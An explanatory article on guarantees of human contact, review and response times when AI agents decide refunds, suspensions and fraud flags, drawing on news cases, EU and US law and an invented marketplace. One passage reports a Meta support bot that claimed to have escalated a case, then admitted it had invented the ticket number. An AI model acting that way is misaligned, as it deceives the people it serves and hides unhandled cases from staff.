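# Guaranteed access to a human when AI agents decide: response times, limits on AI triage, and accountability

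## What a guaranteed route to a human is and what it is meant to prevent

A company or public body that uses AI to handle people's cases offers a guaranteed route to a human if it promises that anyone the AI decides against can reach a staff member who can change the result. Most large organizations still have some form of complaints desk. But software that used to answer questions about a refund or a suspended account now often decides the matter itself, and a customer who wants to complain has to go through the same software first.

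*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Amy Pollick tried to reach a person at PayPal in the summer of 2026, after hackers emptied her account. The company's automated assistant replied that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes," and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times, and no person ever joined the chat. Pollick also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. Her efforts went on for two weeks, until Elliott, who runs a consumer advocacy organization, contacted PayPal himself. Someone from the company then called her, apologized and returned the $125 she had lost.

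PayPal's assistant never decided whether Pollick should get her money back, and she had no way to get her case to the people at PayPal who could. Once they knew of it, they settled it quickly.

### The basic terms, and an invented marketplace

An invented example makes the terms easier to understand. A large online marketplace uses AI to decide on refunds and to suspend the accounts of buyers and sellers who look like fraudsters. Sixty people an hour ask for a human. All figures for this marketplace are illustrative.

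The marketplace uses an AI agent, an AI system that handles a case and acts on it (refuses, pays, suspends) without a person approving each step. A chatbot that only tells a buyer where to find the returns form is not an agent. When the marketplace's agent refuses a refund, nobody on the staff has looked at the buyer's claim.

Some of the agent's decisions are consequential, meaning that they materially affect a person's money, work, health, housing, legal position or access to an essential service. Suspending a full-time seller is clearly consequential because it stops her income. Refusing a refund on a phone case probably isn't. Pollick's $125 falls somewhere in between, and Elliott complains that American laws on automated decisions, which list areas such as credit, housing and health care, leave out losses like hers.

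Escalation means passing a case from the AI agent to a human, either because the seller asks or because the agent hands it over unprompted. Triage means sorting cases, by the agent or other software, to decide who reaches a human, in what order and when. The marketplace's triage might put a suspended seller ahead of a buyer with a late parcel. It might also prevent escalation by sending the buyer back to a help page.

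A service level is a target for answering a stated share of requests within a stated time, such as 95% within three minutes. At 60 requests an hour, the marketplace would meet that target by answering 57 in time. It could leave the other three people waiting for hours without breaking its commitment, unless it had also promised a maximum wait.

Cases like this already occur on real marketplaces. In Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence*, an eBay seller describes listing a grapefruit spoon, which eBay took down the next day under its knife policy. The seller appealed, and eBay quickly replied that the spoon broke its rules on bladed items and that the seller could not appeal again. The chatbot then showed the same list of options four times. The seller kept choosing "none of these" and finally gave up. The seller is sure that AI handles both the listing checks and the appeals, but an outsider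 can only guess.

### Contact, review and a deadline

"You can always talk to a person" may mean any of three things. The first is human contact, where the person affected reaches a staff member who answers in real time or at an agreed time. The second is human review, where someone with the authority and information to change the decision looks at it afresh. The third is a decision by a deadline, so the person affected knows what day an answer is due.

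Contact with a person, review of the decision and a timely response can each exist without the others. A friendly employee who can only read out the AI agent's note gives the seller contact but no review. A specialist can reopen the file and review the decision without ever speaking to the seller. An automatic refusal after two minutes would meet any realistic deadline with neither contact nor review.

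Natalia Garcia, who sells real estate in Florida, eventually spoke to a person at Meta, but the call did not get her Facebook account back. According to CBS News Miami, she was locked out on November 24 of the account, which she had used for 15 years and relied on for clients. She had to log in to appeal, which she could not do because Facebook had disabled the account. She eventually appealed through her Instagram profile, and on New Year's Eve a man from Meta, which owns both services, phoned her. He told her that the company could give no reason for closing the account and that she could not get it back. Meanwhile, the television station had spent weeks pressing Meta. On January 2 a spokesperson promised to investigate, and Garcia regained access about a week later. She estimates that she lost over $10,000 in sales.

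A human did call Garcia, but he either lacked the power to restore her account or did not know that a colleague had it. Meta could restore the account, as it turned out. Garcia knew of no date by which Meta had to answer her. The only deadline was for her appeal, which her page set at 30 days, though Facebook typically allows 180. Meta cited privacy and never disclosed why it had closed the account, so nobody outside the company knows whether software made the decision or whether anyone reread the file before the call.

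Paying to reach a human does not guarantee a review either. Li (2026) reports in *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* that Meta suspended the account of Stan McDowall, a New Zealand wedding photographer, in May under its rule against exploiting people for profit. He suspects that a post seeking a paid babysitter triggered the suspension. McDowall paid $72 for a subscription that let him speak to a human agent, raised his query five times, and was then blocked. Meanwhile, Meta charged him $1,319.39 for advertisements he could not pause.

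Similar complaints appear in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The case drew more than 750 public comments. Some commenters had opened new accounts just to buy the subscription, which advertises 24-hour agent support, and still got no meaningful help.

A fast answer to an appeal leaves the user no better off if nobody has reviewed the case. In BBC News' *'There is a problem'*, Sam Tall, a 21-year-old from Bournemouth, says his Instagram appeal was rejected after two minutes. He was certain that no human had seen it, and although he cannot know that, two minutes leaves little time to read a file.

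Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost accounts holding 20 years of memories. She told the reporter that her only recourse had been AI chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human*). According to TechRadar's *'It feels almost sick to me'*, Meta closed her appeal within minutes and allowed no further appeal, and she could not reach a person even after paying for faster service.

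The Oversight Board objects to appeals that rerun the same automated process on the same inputs, because there is no reason to expect a different result. It wants users to be able to give their reasons in writing and companies to prioritize human review in edge cases, above all where someone loses a whole account over a single violation. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* goes further on permanent bans of established accounts run by real people, recommending both mandatory human review and an appeals process with a time limit. Asking for both makes sense, because a company could easily provide one and neglect the other.

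Nearly all of this evidence comes from users who were angry enough to go to a reporter or write to the Board, and most of it concerns one company. It shows that a company can keep one of the three promises without keeping the others, but not how often this happens.

### What makes an offer a guarantee

PayPal tells users on its help pages that if the AI can't resolve a topic, they "can still be connected to a live agent." Pollick's experience is hard to reconcile with that promise, but it would be hard to say when PayPal broke it, because it sets no time limit. It also doesn't specify who decides that the AI has failed, or whether the live agent is allowed to return any money.

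A guarantee closes those gaps. It has five parts:

1. It names the people who may invoke it, and for which decisions.
2. It sets a time limit.
3. It puts the case before a human with the authority to change the outcome.
4. It requires a record of the request, the time taken and the result.
5. It attaches a consequence to failure.

Under a short version of the guarantee, any seller whose account the marketplace's AI agent suspends could ask for a review. A member of staff who can lift the suspension would decide within two working days (also an illustrative figure) and send written reasons. The marketplace would log each request and its outcome, and pay the seller a fixed sum for every day it is late. A suspended seller could then tell whether the marketplace had kept its promise, and so could an outsider with access to the log.

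A company that offers a guarantee must also define who can use it, including whether it covers people with free accounts. An informal "contact us" option doesn't require that decision. Alexander Paykin, a technology attorney, told CBS News Miami that the holder of a free account can expect only limited support. That is reasonable for casual users but less convincing for someone like Garcia, whose clients found her through her account. The company can set eligibility by account type or by what the person stands to lose.

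New Zealand has tried an escalation channel that lacks most of the five parts. In October 2025 the minister for small business opened a government inbox for firms that believed Meta had wrongly suspended them. Li reports that by the following October, officials had forwarded to Meta 457 matters from roughly 192 people and businesses. They did not know how many got their accounts back, because Meta would not discuss individual accounts on privacy grounds. Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach, recovered hers after nine months, about two days after her member of parliament told her he had heard nothing. She had tried so many routes that she could not say which one worked. The inbox may have helped her and many others, but the ministry has no record of outcomes to show whether it did.

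The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, comes much closer to the real thing:

- Workers may ask the platform to review a decision, and their representatives may ask on their behalf.
- The platform must answer in writing, with precise reasons, within two weeks of the request.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must put it right or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.
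- Data protection authorities can fine platforms that ignore these duties, and platforms may not retaliate against workers who complain.

The directive also treats contact and review as separate duties. According to the National Law Review's summary, a human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must designate a contact person to explain automated decisions. A platform that provided a contact person but never answered a request for review would still be in breach.

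Even so, the directive, read literally, starts its two deadlines on different days. The platform has two weeks from adopting a decision to correct it, and two weeks from the worker's request to reply. A courier who asks for a review on the tenth day could therefore get a timely reply after the deadline for correction had passed. The directive is also new in practice. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described their progress in August as slow. The Czech draft would bring its key provisions into force only in January 2027.

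Customers have less to rely on than couriers do, although Spain and California have legislated on response times. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) lists California's act as passed in September 2026. The act calls for large companies to make a good-faith effort at contact.

Where no guarantee exists, people seem to reach a human through personal or media contacts. Elliott helped Pollick, and a television station helped Garcia. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case, whom an Instagram user had threatened with violence, got Meta to examine the threats only because she knew people who worked there. The Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. Reporters write about the cases they fix, so these stories overstate how well publicity works and leave out people who never found a reporter.

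### The case for AI handling, and the worry about it

Guaranteeing a route to a human does not require putting a person on every case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots handle large volumes of routine questions quickly, cheaply and around the clock. Elliott, who wants a legal right to a human in every consumer transaction, accepts that a machine can reset a password or trace a refund faster than a person could. If a buyer's parcel never arrives and the hypothetical marketplace's AI agent refunds her in 20 seconds at midnight, she does not need a human.

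Business groups add that human contact creates its own problems. They argued in a submission to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that telephone staff often cannot verify a caller without documents, that recorded calls accumulate sensitive information, and that strict time limits cause staff to make mistakes. Callers who reach a person may still not get their problem fixed. One of Elliott's readers could not correct a doctor's appointment because the employee she spoke to kept repeating the same stock phrase.

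Customers have mostly told pollsters that they want to talk to a person. An Ipsos paper that the Assembly committee cites found that 88% preferred talking to a human and only 35% thought chatbots solved their problems effectively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, though only a minority of those would wait longer than five minutes. Both surveys date from about 2024, when people were judging much weaker systems than companies can now deploy. Dislike of chatbots may well fade as the agents improve, which would weaken any case for human access that rests on it.

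Better AI agents will make fewer mistakes, but the worry about control will remain. The agent that made a decision also controls access to the person who could correct it, and the company saves money whenever a case ends without a human. Anyone the agent wrongs still has to ask it for help and rely on it to pass the request along.

A support bot may say it is escalating a case when it is not. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* describes the experience of Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator in Washington State who needed to change the name on his Facebook page to get paid. After days without progress, he asked the support bot whether it was really escalating his case. The bot said it was, gave him a case number, and told him to expect a response from a human agent soon. When he pressed further, it said it had made up the number and had never created a ticket.

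Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, was not surprised. She told KIRO 7 that developers optimize chatbots to satisfy the user, and by that measure a made-up ticket number counts as a success if the user is happy with it. Her account fits the exchange, though nobody outside Meta has examined what the bot was built to do. Meta did not answer the station's questions.

On the invented marketplace, the same failure would be very hard to notice. The figure of 60 requests an hour comes from a log that may include only the requests the AI agent passed on. If the agent falsely tells a suspended seller that it has escalated her case, she is not counted among the 60, and nobody at the marketplace knows she is waiting for a call.

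## Deciding which decisions carry the guarantee

The invented marketplace's AI agent makes thousands of decisions a day (an illustrative figure), and few of them matter enough for anyone to contest. Promising human review of them all would be expensive, so the marketplace needs a way to choose which decisions carry the guarantee. It should be able to explain that choice to a seller it has suspended.

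### Listing and grading the decisions

Staff start by listing everything the agent can do to a person's case. The agent's software permissions are a better source for this list than the company's policy documents, because they show whether it can withhold a payment or close an account. The list should include decisions that look like routine administration. An agent that marks a complaint "resolved" has decided against the person who complained, and an agent that does nothing until the deadline for returns has passed has decided against the customer who wanted to return something.

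Staff then grade each decision on four points:

1. Severity is how much the person loses if the agent is wrong. A week without sales is trivial to the marketplace but not to the seller, and the seller's loss is the one to grade.
2. Reversibility is how much of that loss a later correction would undo.
3. Time until the harm becomes permanent may be hours for someone locked out of a bank account and months for someone owed a small refund.
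4. Likelihood of error is how often the agent gets this kind of decision wrong.

The grades determine different parts of the guarantee, so adding them into one score would be a mistake. Severity and likelihood of error show whether a decision needs a guarantee. The time until harm becomes permanent sets the deadline. Reversibility determines whether a human can step in afterwards or has to approve the decision first.

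Multiplying the likelihood of error by the resulting loss gives a rough ranking of decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the agent's refusals of late-delivery refunds are wrong and cost $12 each, 8% of its refusals of large refunds are wrong and cost $900 each, and 5% of its suspensions are wrong and cost the seller $3,000 each. The average loss per decision is then $0.24, $72 and $150, respectively. Suspensions rank first, even though the agent is wrong less often about them than about large refunds.

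However, an average can hide a rare disaster, and the company estimates the error rate itself and has reason to keep that estimate low. Above some threshold, severity alone should therefore be enough. A decision that could leave someone without a home or livelihood should carry the guarantee no matter how rarely the agent gets it wrong.

Likelihood of error is the hardest of the four to grade. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, covers only people who managed to get a review. Rechecking a random sample of all decisions, including ones nobody contested, gives a less biased estimate. Until the marketplace has done that for a new type of decision, it should assume that errors are common.

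Older evidence suggests that the type of case matters a lot. The research firm Gartner surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023 and reported that chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes but 58% of returns or cancellations. New York City has since cited both figures. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's agents, and an unresolved case is not necessarily a wrong decision. But billing disputes may well remain harder than returns, even if agents now do far better at both.

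### Four marketplace decisions

A late-delivery refund is the easiest decision to grade. Tracking data usually shows when the parcel arrived, the sum is small, and the marketplace can pay it a month later with little harm. The buyer should be able to reach a person if she gets stuck, but she doesn't need a promise that someone will review her case by a set date.

Refusing a $900 refund for a laptop that arrived broken is more serious. The agent has to judge photographs and decide whose account to believe, so it is more likely to be wrong. A late refund would still cover most of the buyer's loss, but the delay could make her miss her bank's deadline for disputing the card payment.

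When the agent suspends a full-time seller, the seller starts losing sales on the first day. Restoring the account doesn't bring those sales back, as Natalia Garcia found with her Facebook account. But a temporary suspension is at least partly reversible, so a human can review it afterwards. The agent should not close an account permanently without a human's approval.

A fraud flag can cause harm even though it is only an internal mark on an account. The agent may later rely on it to hold back a payment, and the account holder cannot contest a flag she doesn't know about. When fraud is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the agent seems accurate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to fraudsters, and that the agent correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest accounts. It then flags 90 fraudsters and 198 honest people, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

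The marketplace might end up with these guarantees, in which every grade and deadline is illustrative:

| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | Time until harm is permanent | Likelihood of error | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-delivery refund refused | Low | Full | Months | Low | Human contact on request, with no promised review |
| Large refund refused | Medium | Nearly full | Weeks | Medium | Human review on request within five working days |
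| Seller suspended | High | Partial | Days | Medium | Human review on request within two working days, written reasons, and a payment for each day of delay; only a human may close the account for good |
| Fraud flag | Low until it blocks a payment, then high | Partial | Days once it blocks a payment | High | Notice when the flag blocks a payment, and human review within one working day without a request |

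Telling sellers they have been flagged could help real fraudsters. The marketplace can limit that problem by notifying sellers only when it withholds money, which they would notice anyway. If a flag leads to a suspension, the seller also gets the guarantee for suspensions.

### Decisions for which the law already requires a human

The marketplace cannot set all of these terms freely, because several laws already give people some right to a human, an explanation or an appeal. Each law covers only certain decisions. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

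| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | An explanation | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |
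| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms' decisions to remove content or suspend accounts for illegality or rule-breaking | A free complaint, which software alone may not decide | In force; small platforms exempt |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through apps | A human decision on suspension, and a written answer to a request for review | National laws due by December 2, 2026; some late |
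| EU rules on distance financial services | Financial services sold through chatbots and similar tools | A human on request before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | In application since June 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force since February 2026 |
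| US state laws on health insurance, including those of California, Texas and Arizona | Refusals to cover care as medically unnecessary | A decision or review by a clinician, or a ban on refusal by software | In force, with details that vary by state |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Decisions on lending, housing, education, work and health care | A right to opt out or, in many cases, to appeal to a human instead | Compliance due by January 1, 2027 |

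Article 22 of the GDPR is the broadest of the European rules. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains that it generally bars solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a contract requires them, the law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for a human. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a seller who trades through a company may not be able to use it. It is also unclear how large a refused refund must be to count as "similarly significant."

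In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Member states seem to have resisted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to remove the changes to the article's structure.

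Ministers settled their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's detailed summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once its members agree on a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Commission's wording could still return in those talks, but for now the existing article applies.

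The part of the package that amends the AI Act moved faster. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on May 7. The EU adopted it on June 29, postponing the main rules for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then. Even afterwards, it will not require anyone to reconsider the decision. It will also do little for the marketplace's users, because the Act's high-risk list does not cover refunds and its credit-scoring entry expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud.

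The EU's financial rules give borrowers a stronger right to human involvement than they give other customers. Since November 20, 2026, under the new Consumer Credit Directive, when software assesses a loan applicant's creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a human to review both the assessment and the lending decision. The separate rules on distance sales mainly give customers the right to have a person explain the product.

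Health-insurance laws in some American states put the human earlier in the process, so patients should not have to appeal to get a clinician's judgment. Since 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, and Arizona has required a medical director to review them individually since July 2026. However, states generally cannot regulate health plans in which employers pay claims from their own funds, and those plans cover most American workers insured through their jobs.

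On the marketplace, a suspended seller in the EU is in the strongest position. The Digital Services Act gives her at least six months to complain free of charge and requires qualified staff to supervise the decision. An older EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses entitles her to reasons for the suspension, although the Digital Omnibus would repeal parts of that regulation. The Platform Work Directive probably would not protect her, because she sells products rather than her labor, but it would protect a courier who delivers her goods.

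A user's rights depend heavily on where they live. The Meta users in Britain, Canada, Florida and New Zealand who lost their accounts could not rely on the Digital Services Act, because none of them lived in the EU.

The buyer with the broken laptop has much less protection, even in the EU. Consumer law may entitle her to a refund, and she can sue for it. But unless losing $900 counts as a significant effect under the GDPR, none of the laws in the table requires the marketplace to have a human reconsider its refusal.

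### The missing right in consumer dealings

In October 2024 the European Commission published a "fitness check," a review of whether three older consumer directives still worked online. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, reports its finding that consumers have no right that applies across all sectors to demand human contact when a business has them deal with an AI chatbot. Traders must already supply a telephone number and an email address, and according to the blog, a chatbot cannot be the only way to reach them. These requirements help a buyer contact the trader but don't entitle her to have anyone reconsider a refused refund.

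DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, saw less need for a new right. It argued that the AI Act already covers chatbots in high-risk areas, that customers of financial services have their own right to a human, and that the EU should enforce existing laws better before adding more. This argument works reasonably well for someone applying for a loan, but neither law helps the buyer with the broken laptop.

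The European Commission listed customer-service chatbots among the problems in its July 2025 consultation (Lewis Silkin, 2025). On November 11, 2026, it published its proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

Article 25 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require traders to let consumers communicate with a human on request "when other means are not effective," according to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* describes this as a right for existing customers who cannot find a solution, and notes that chatbots would remain legal. The act would cover every consumer-facing trader, not only online platforms, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus*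 (2026). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that breaking one of the act's new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice.

If it became law, the proposal would fill the gap in contact that the fitness check found. It would do less about review, because an employee who can't change a refusal would arguably still provide "communication with a human." The condition also raises the question of who decides that the chatbot has failed, which PayPal's help pages left open. A company that believes its agent works well will tend to think other means are effective.

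Consumers cannot use the new right yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force, so they are unlikely to apply before 2028.

California already has a narrower rule that ties human contact to a particular type of case. Assembly Bill 578 covers food delivery platforms. The governor approved it on October 6, 2025, after a final Assembly vote of 66 to 0, as LegiScan's *Food delivery platforms* (2025) records, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* sets out its main terms:

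- If an order never arrives or the platform delivers it incorrectly, the customer gets a refund, including taxes, fees and tips.
- The money goes back to the original form of payment, so the platform cannot offer only credit in its app.
- The platform may refuse only if it can show that the customer was responsible or that there is evidence of fraud.
- If the automated system cannot resolve the problem, the customer must be able to reach a human customer service representative.

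The refund rule makes the right to reach a human much more useful. A customer whose dinner never came can tell the representative what the platform owes her, and the platform has to justify a refusal. She does not have to prove that software made the original decision. But the law covers very few situations, and like the European proposal, it brings in a human only after automation has failed.

Melody Morehouse, who wrote the Contact Center Pipeline article, recommends that other businesses use the law as a template. She would guarantee human handling for undelivered goods, botched service, fraud claims and security problems, and make the option to reach a person especially prominent after one or two failed automated attempts. Morehouse directs regulatory compliance at Gryphon AI, a software company that sells compliance tools and has an interest in businesses taking such laws seriously.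 Still, counting failed attempts is easier than judging whether a chatbot was "effective."

### Adding a human in name only

Laws that apply only to solely automated decisions seem easy to avoid. A company could have an employee click "approve" on whatever the AI agent proposes and then say that a human decided. As an illustration, an employee on the marketplace who approved 400 suspensions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to review the file.

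European courts have not always accepted that a person's involvement stops a decision from counting as automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

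Regulators can also impose large penalties. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22, and describes the test as whether a human was meaningfully involved. The UK's 2025 act includes that test. California's regulations require the human to understand the software's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

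The objection is weaker in law than it first appears, but it remains a practical problem because a suspended seller cannot see how long an employee spent on her file or whether that employee ever disagrees with the agent. She may have to sue to find out, as Uber's drivers did.

A company that writes its own guarantee can avoid the dispute by applying it to a decision regardless of who or what made it. The marketplace would promise a review of every seller suspension, so a seller would not need to prove that an AI agent suspended her. The Digital Services Act handles complaints about account suspensions this way. This approach costs more because it also covers decisions that staff made carefully, but it removes any reason to add an employee just to escape the rule. The reviewer could still approve suspensions without properly examining them if the marketplace allows too little time for each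 file.

### Promising a human for everything

Elliott proposes a right to reach a human in every consumer transaction, but people with late parcels could then fill the queue and leave suspended sellers waiting behind them.

The marketplace's 60 requests an hour show when this would happen. Suppose six come from suspended sellers and the staff can handle only 50 requests an hour. The backlog grows by ten an hour, so after eight hours 80 people are waiting. In a single queue, a seller who joins at that point waits 96 minutes. If sellers go first, they use six of the 50 places each hour and wait only a few minutes. The backlog is still 80 people, but nearly all of them have smaller problems. (These figures are illustrative as well.)

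The worry is therefore justified if everyone shares one queue and the company has too few staff, but it is a weaker argument against offering everyone human contact. Review is different because it takes much longer. If a call takes six minutes and a proper review takes an hour, promising to review every refused $12 refund would force the marketplace to hire many more people or review cases superficially. A sensible compromise is to offer human contact to everyone and guarantee review only for decisions with high enough grades.

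If only a short list of decisions carries the guarantee of review, the marketplace could be tempted to avoid it by calling suspensions "temporary restrictions". The marketplace should therefore define these decisions by their effect, so that anything that stops a seller from trading for more than, say, a day counts as a suspension, whatever the company calls it.

Grades for whole categories will also be wrong for some people. A late parcel is usually a nuisance, but it is serious for someone waiting for a wheelchair part. The employee who takes that person's call should be able to move the case into a higher category without asking the AI agent to grade it again.

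## Writing the response-time commitment

Once the marketplace has promised a suspended seller that she can reach a human, it has to tell her how soon. A promise of "within three minutes" leaves open when the three minutes begin, who has to answer, how many people the company may keep waiting longer, and whether the promise holds at midnight. Legislators in Spain and California recently decided most of these points. Their answers differ a good deal, so they are useful to anyone writing a commitment, even a company that neither law covers.

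### Who can rely on the Spanish and Californian laws

Spain adopted its customer service act, Ley 10/2025, in December 2025. According to the official text, BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), companies have 12 months from its entry into force to adapt, which gives them until December 28, 2026. (The preamble still mentions six months, presumably left over from an earlier draft.)

The act covers companies of any size that supply water, gas or electricity, carry passengers by air, rail, sea or coach, deliver mail, or provide telecommunications or financial services. Where a sector has its own customer service rules, as finance and telecommunications do, those rules take precedence. Other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain, wherever they are based, come under the act if they met any one of three thresholds in the previous year, alone or as part of a group: at least 250 workers, more than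 €50 million in turnover, or more than €43 million on the balance sheet.

California's act, Assembly Bill 1609, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide that serve people with a California account address. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, exempts several groups:

- hospitals, when they communicate about care, appointments or billing
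- credit reporting agencies
- lines that serve only employees or other businesses
- telephone and water services that already comply with the state utility commission's rules

California's act also excludes services that offer a free version, and Spain's applies only when the customer gives something in return. A free social media account like Natalia Garcia's would probably fall outside both.

Suppose the marketplace is large enough for both laws. Its Spanish buyers could rely on the act, but its full-time sellers probably could not, because it protects consumers and someone who sells for a living is acting as a business. A seller in California may qualify, since the law there defines a customer as any natural person who lives in the state, though the marketplace might avoid that law by serving sellers on a separate business line. Sellers have the most to lose from a suspension, so the marketplace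 should write their protection into its own terms.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The response-time clock could start when the customer first makes contact, when she asks for a person, or when the AI agent transfers her to one. The last option is the worst for her because the agent decides when the clock starts. Under that option, the clock would never have started for Daniel Fisk Bennett, whose support bot invented a ticket number.

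Both laws measure response time from when the customer asks for a person, so neither counts the time she spent with the bot beforehand. That is fair to the company if she was happy to try the bot first, but less fair to her if she spent 20 minutes looking for a way to reach a person. In Spain, she must be able to ask from the main menu and at any later point in a conversation with a bot. In California, the system need only respond to commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests.

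Spain sets a second time limit for telephone calls. Article 10.3 requires companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes "on average," and an answer counts only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person. A bot that allows both would apparently be enough. The Article 8 limit for reaching a person starts only when the caller asks for one, so the caller could wait nearly three minutes for the bot and nearly three more for a person without the company missing either target.

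In June 2026, a coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for the response-time clock to start only if the chatbot was "unable to address the customer's concerns" (CalChamber, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots*, 2026). Legislators did not add that condition, which would have let the company decide whether its own chatbot had failed. The European Commission's proposed right to human contact has the same weakness.

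An automatic acknowledgment should never count as meeting the response-time commitment. Spain's act requires a person to answer in real time and identify themselves at the start of the conversation. Under the act, that person is also expected to have training suited to the company's business.

CalChamber asked whether reaching any live representative would meet California's time limit, or whether it had to be someone able to deal with the problem, such as a fraud specialist. The final text seems to accept anyone who provides customer service. An employee could answer after two minutes, transfer the seller to another queue and still meet the 15-minute limit.

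The marketplace could require that whoever answers a suspended seller be able to lift the suspension. That would be best for the seller, but it would tie up senior staff on calls that often need only an explanation. To save their time, the marketplace could instead require that the person who answers be able to open the file and register a request for review, and set a separate deadline for the review.

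### The percentile and the meaning of "on average"

A company that promises to answer everyone within three minutes will break its promise the first time several people call at once. Spain's act therefore requires companies to ensure that staff answer 95% of requests for a person, "de media" (on average), in less than three minutes (Article 8.2). The act does not define "on average," though whether a company complies can depend on how the phrase is interpreted.

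Suppose 100 people ask the marketplace for a human, and 80 wait one minute, 15 wait eight minutes and five wait 40 minutes.

If the act means that 95 people must each get an answer within three minutes, the marketplace fails badly, because only 80 did. But the act could also mean that the fastest 95 must wait less than three minutes on average. They waited 200 minutes in total (80 × 1 + 15 × 8), an average of about 2.1 minutes, so the marketplace would pass. If the average must include all 100 people, it is four minutes, and the marketplace would fail.

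The reading based on the fastest 95 allows some long waits. If 80 people were answered after one minute, the next 15 could each wait more than 13 minutes before the average reached three minutes. The last five could wait any length of time, because the calculation would exclude them.

A company might also average its daily results. Suppose it receives 100 requests on each of nine quiet days and answers 99% in time, then receives 1,000 on one busy day and answers 60% in time. The average of the ten daily percentages is just over 95%, but only 78% of people got a human in time, because most requests came on the busy day. Spanish companies must evaluate their service annually, so the averaging period could conceivably be a year.

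The lenient reading is more natural grammatically, since "on average" is next to the waiting time, but the strict reading better fits the act's stated purpose of setting minimum levels of quality. Until a regulator or court settles the question, a cautious company should aim to answer 95% of people within three minutes each.

California's act requires a good-faith effort to connect each customer within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. It sets no percentile target. Of the marketplace's 100 people, 95 got through in time. The other five waited 40 minutes, which missed the act's standard unless the marketplace had offered them such appointments.

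Even those five waits would not necessarily break the law, because a company satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. The National Law Review concludes that the act does not impose strict liability for every missed time. The marketplace would therefore probably comply in California, but in Spain the same waits could pass or fail depending on how two words are interpreted.

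A company writing its own commitment can avoid the problem by leaving out the average. It can promise to answer 95% of each calendar month's requests within three minutes and set a maximum wait for the rest.

The commitment should also apply its percentage target separately to the most serious cases. A 95% target allows three late answers among the marketplace's 60 requests an hour. If six of those requests come from suspended sellers, all three late answers could go to them, and half of those sellers would wait too long even though the marketplace met its target.

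The marketplace should also count anyone who gives up after three minutes as a late answer. If the five people who waited 40 minutes had hung up instead, and the marketplace had deleted them from its log, the share answered within three minutes would have risen from 80% to 84%.

### Opening hours and booked calls

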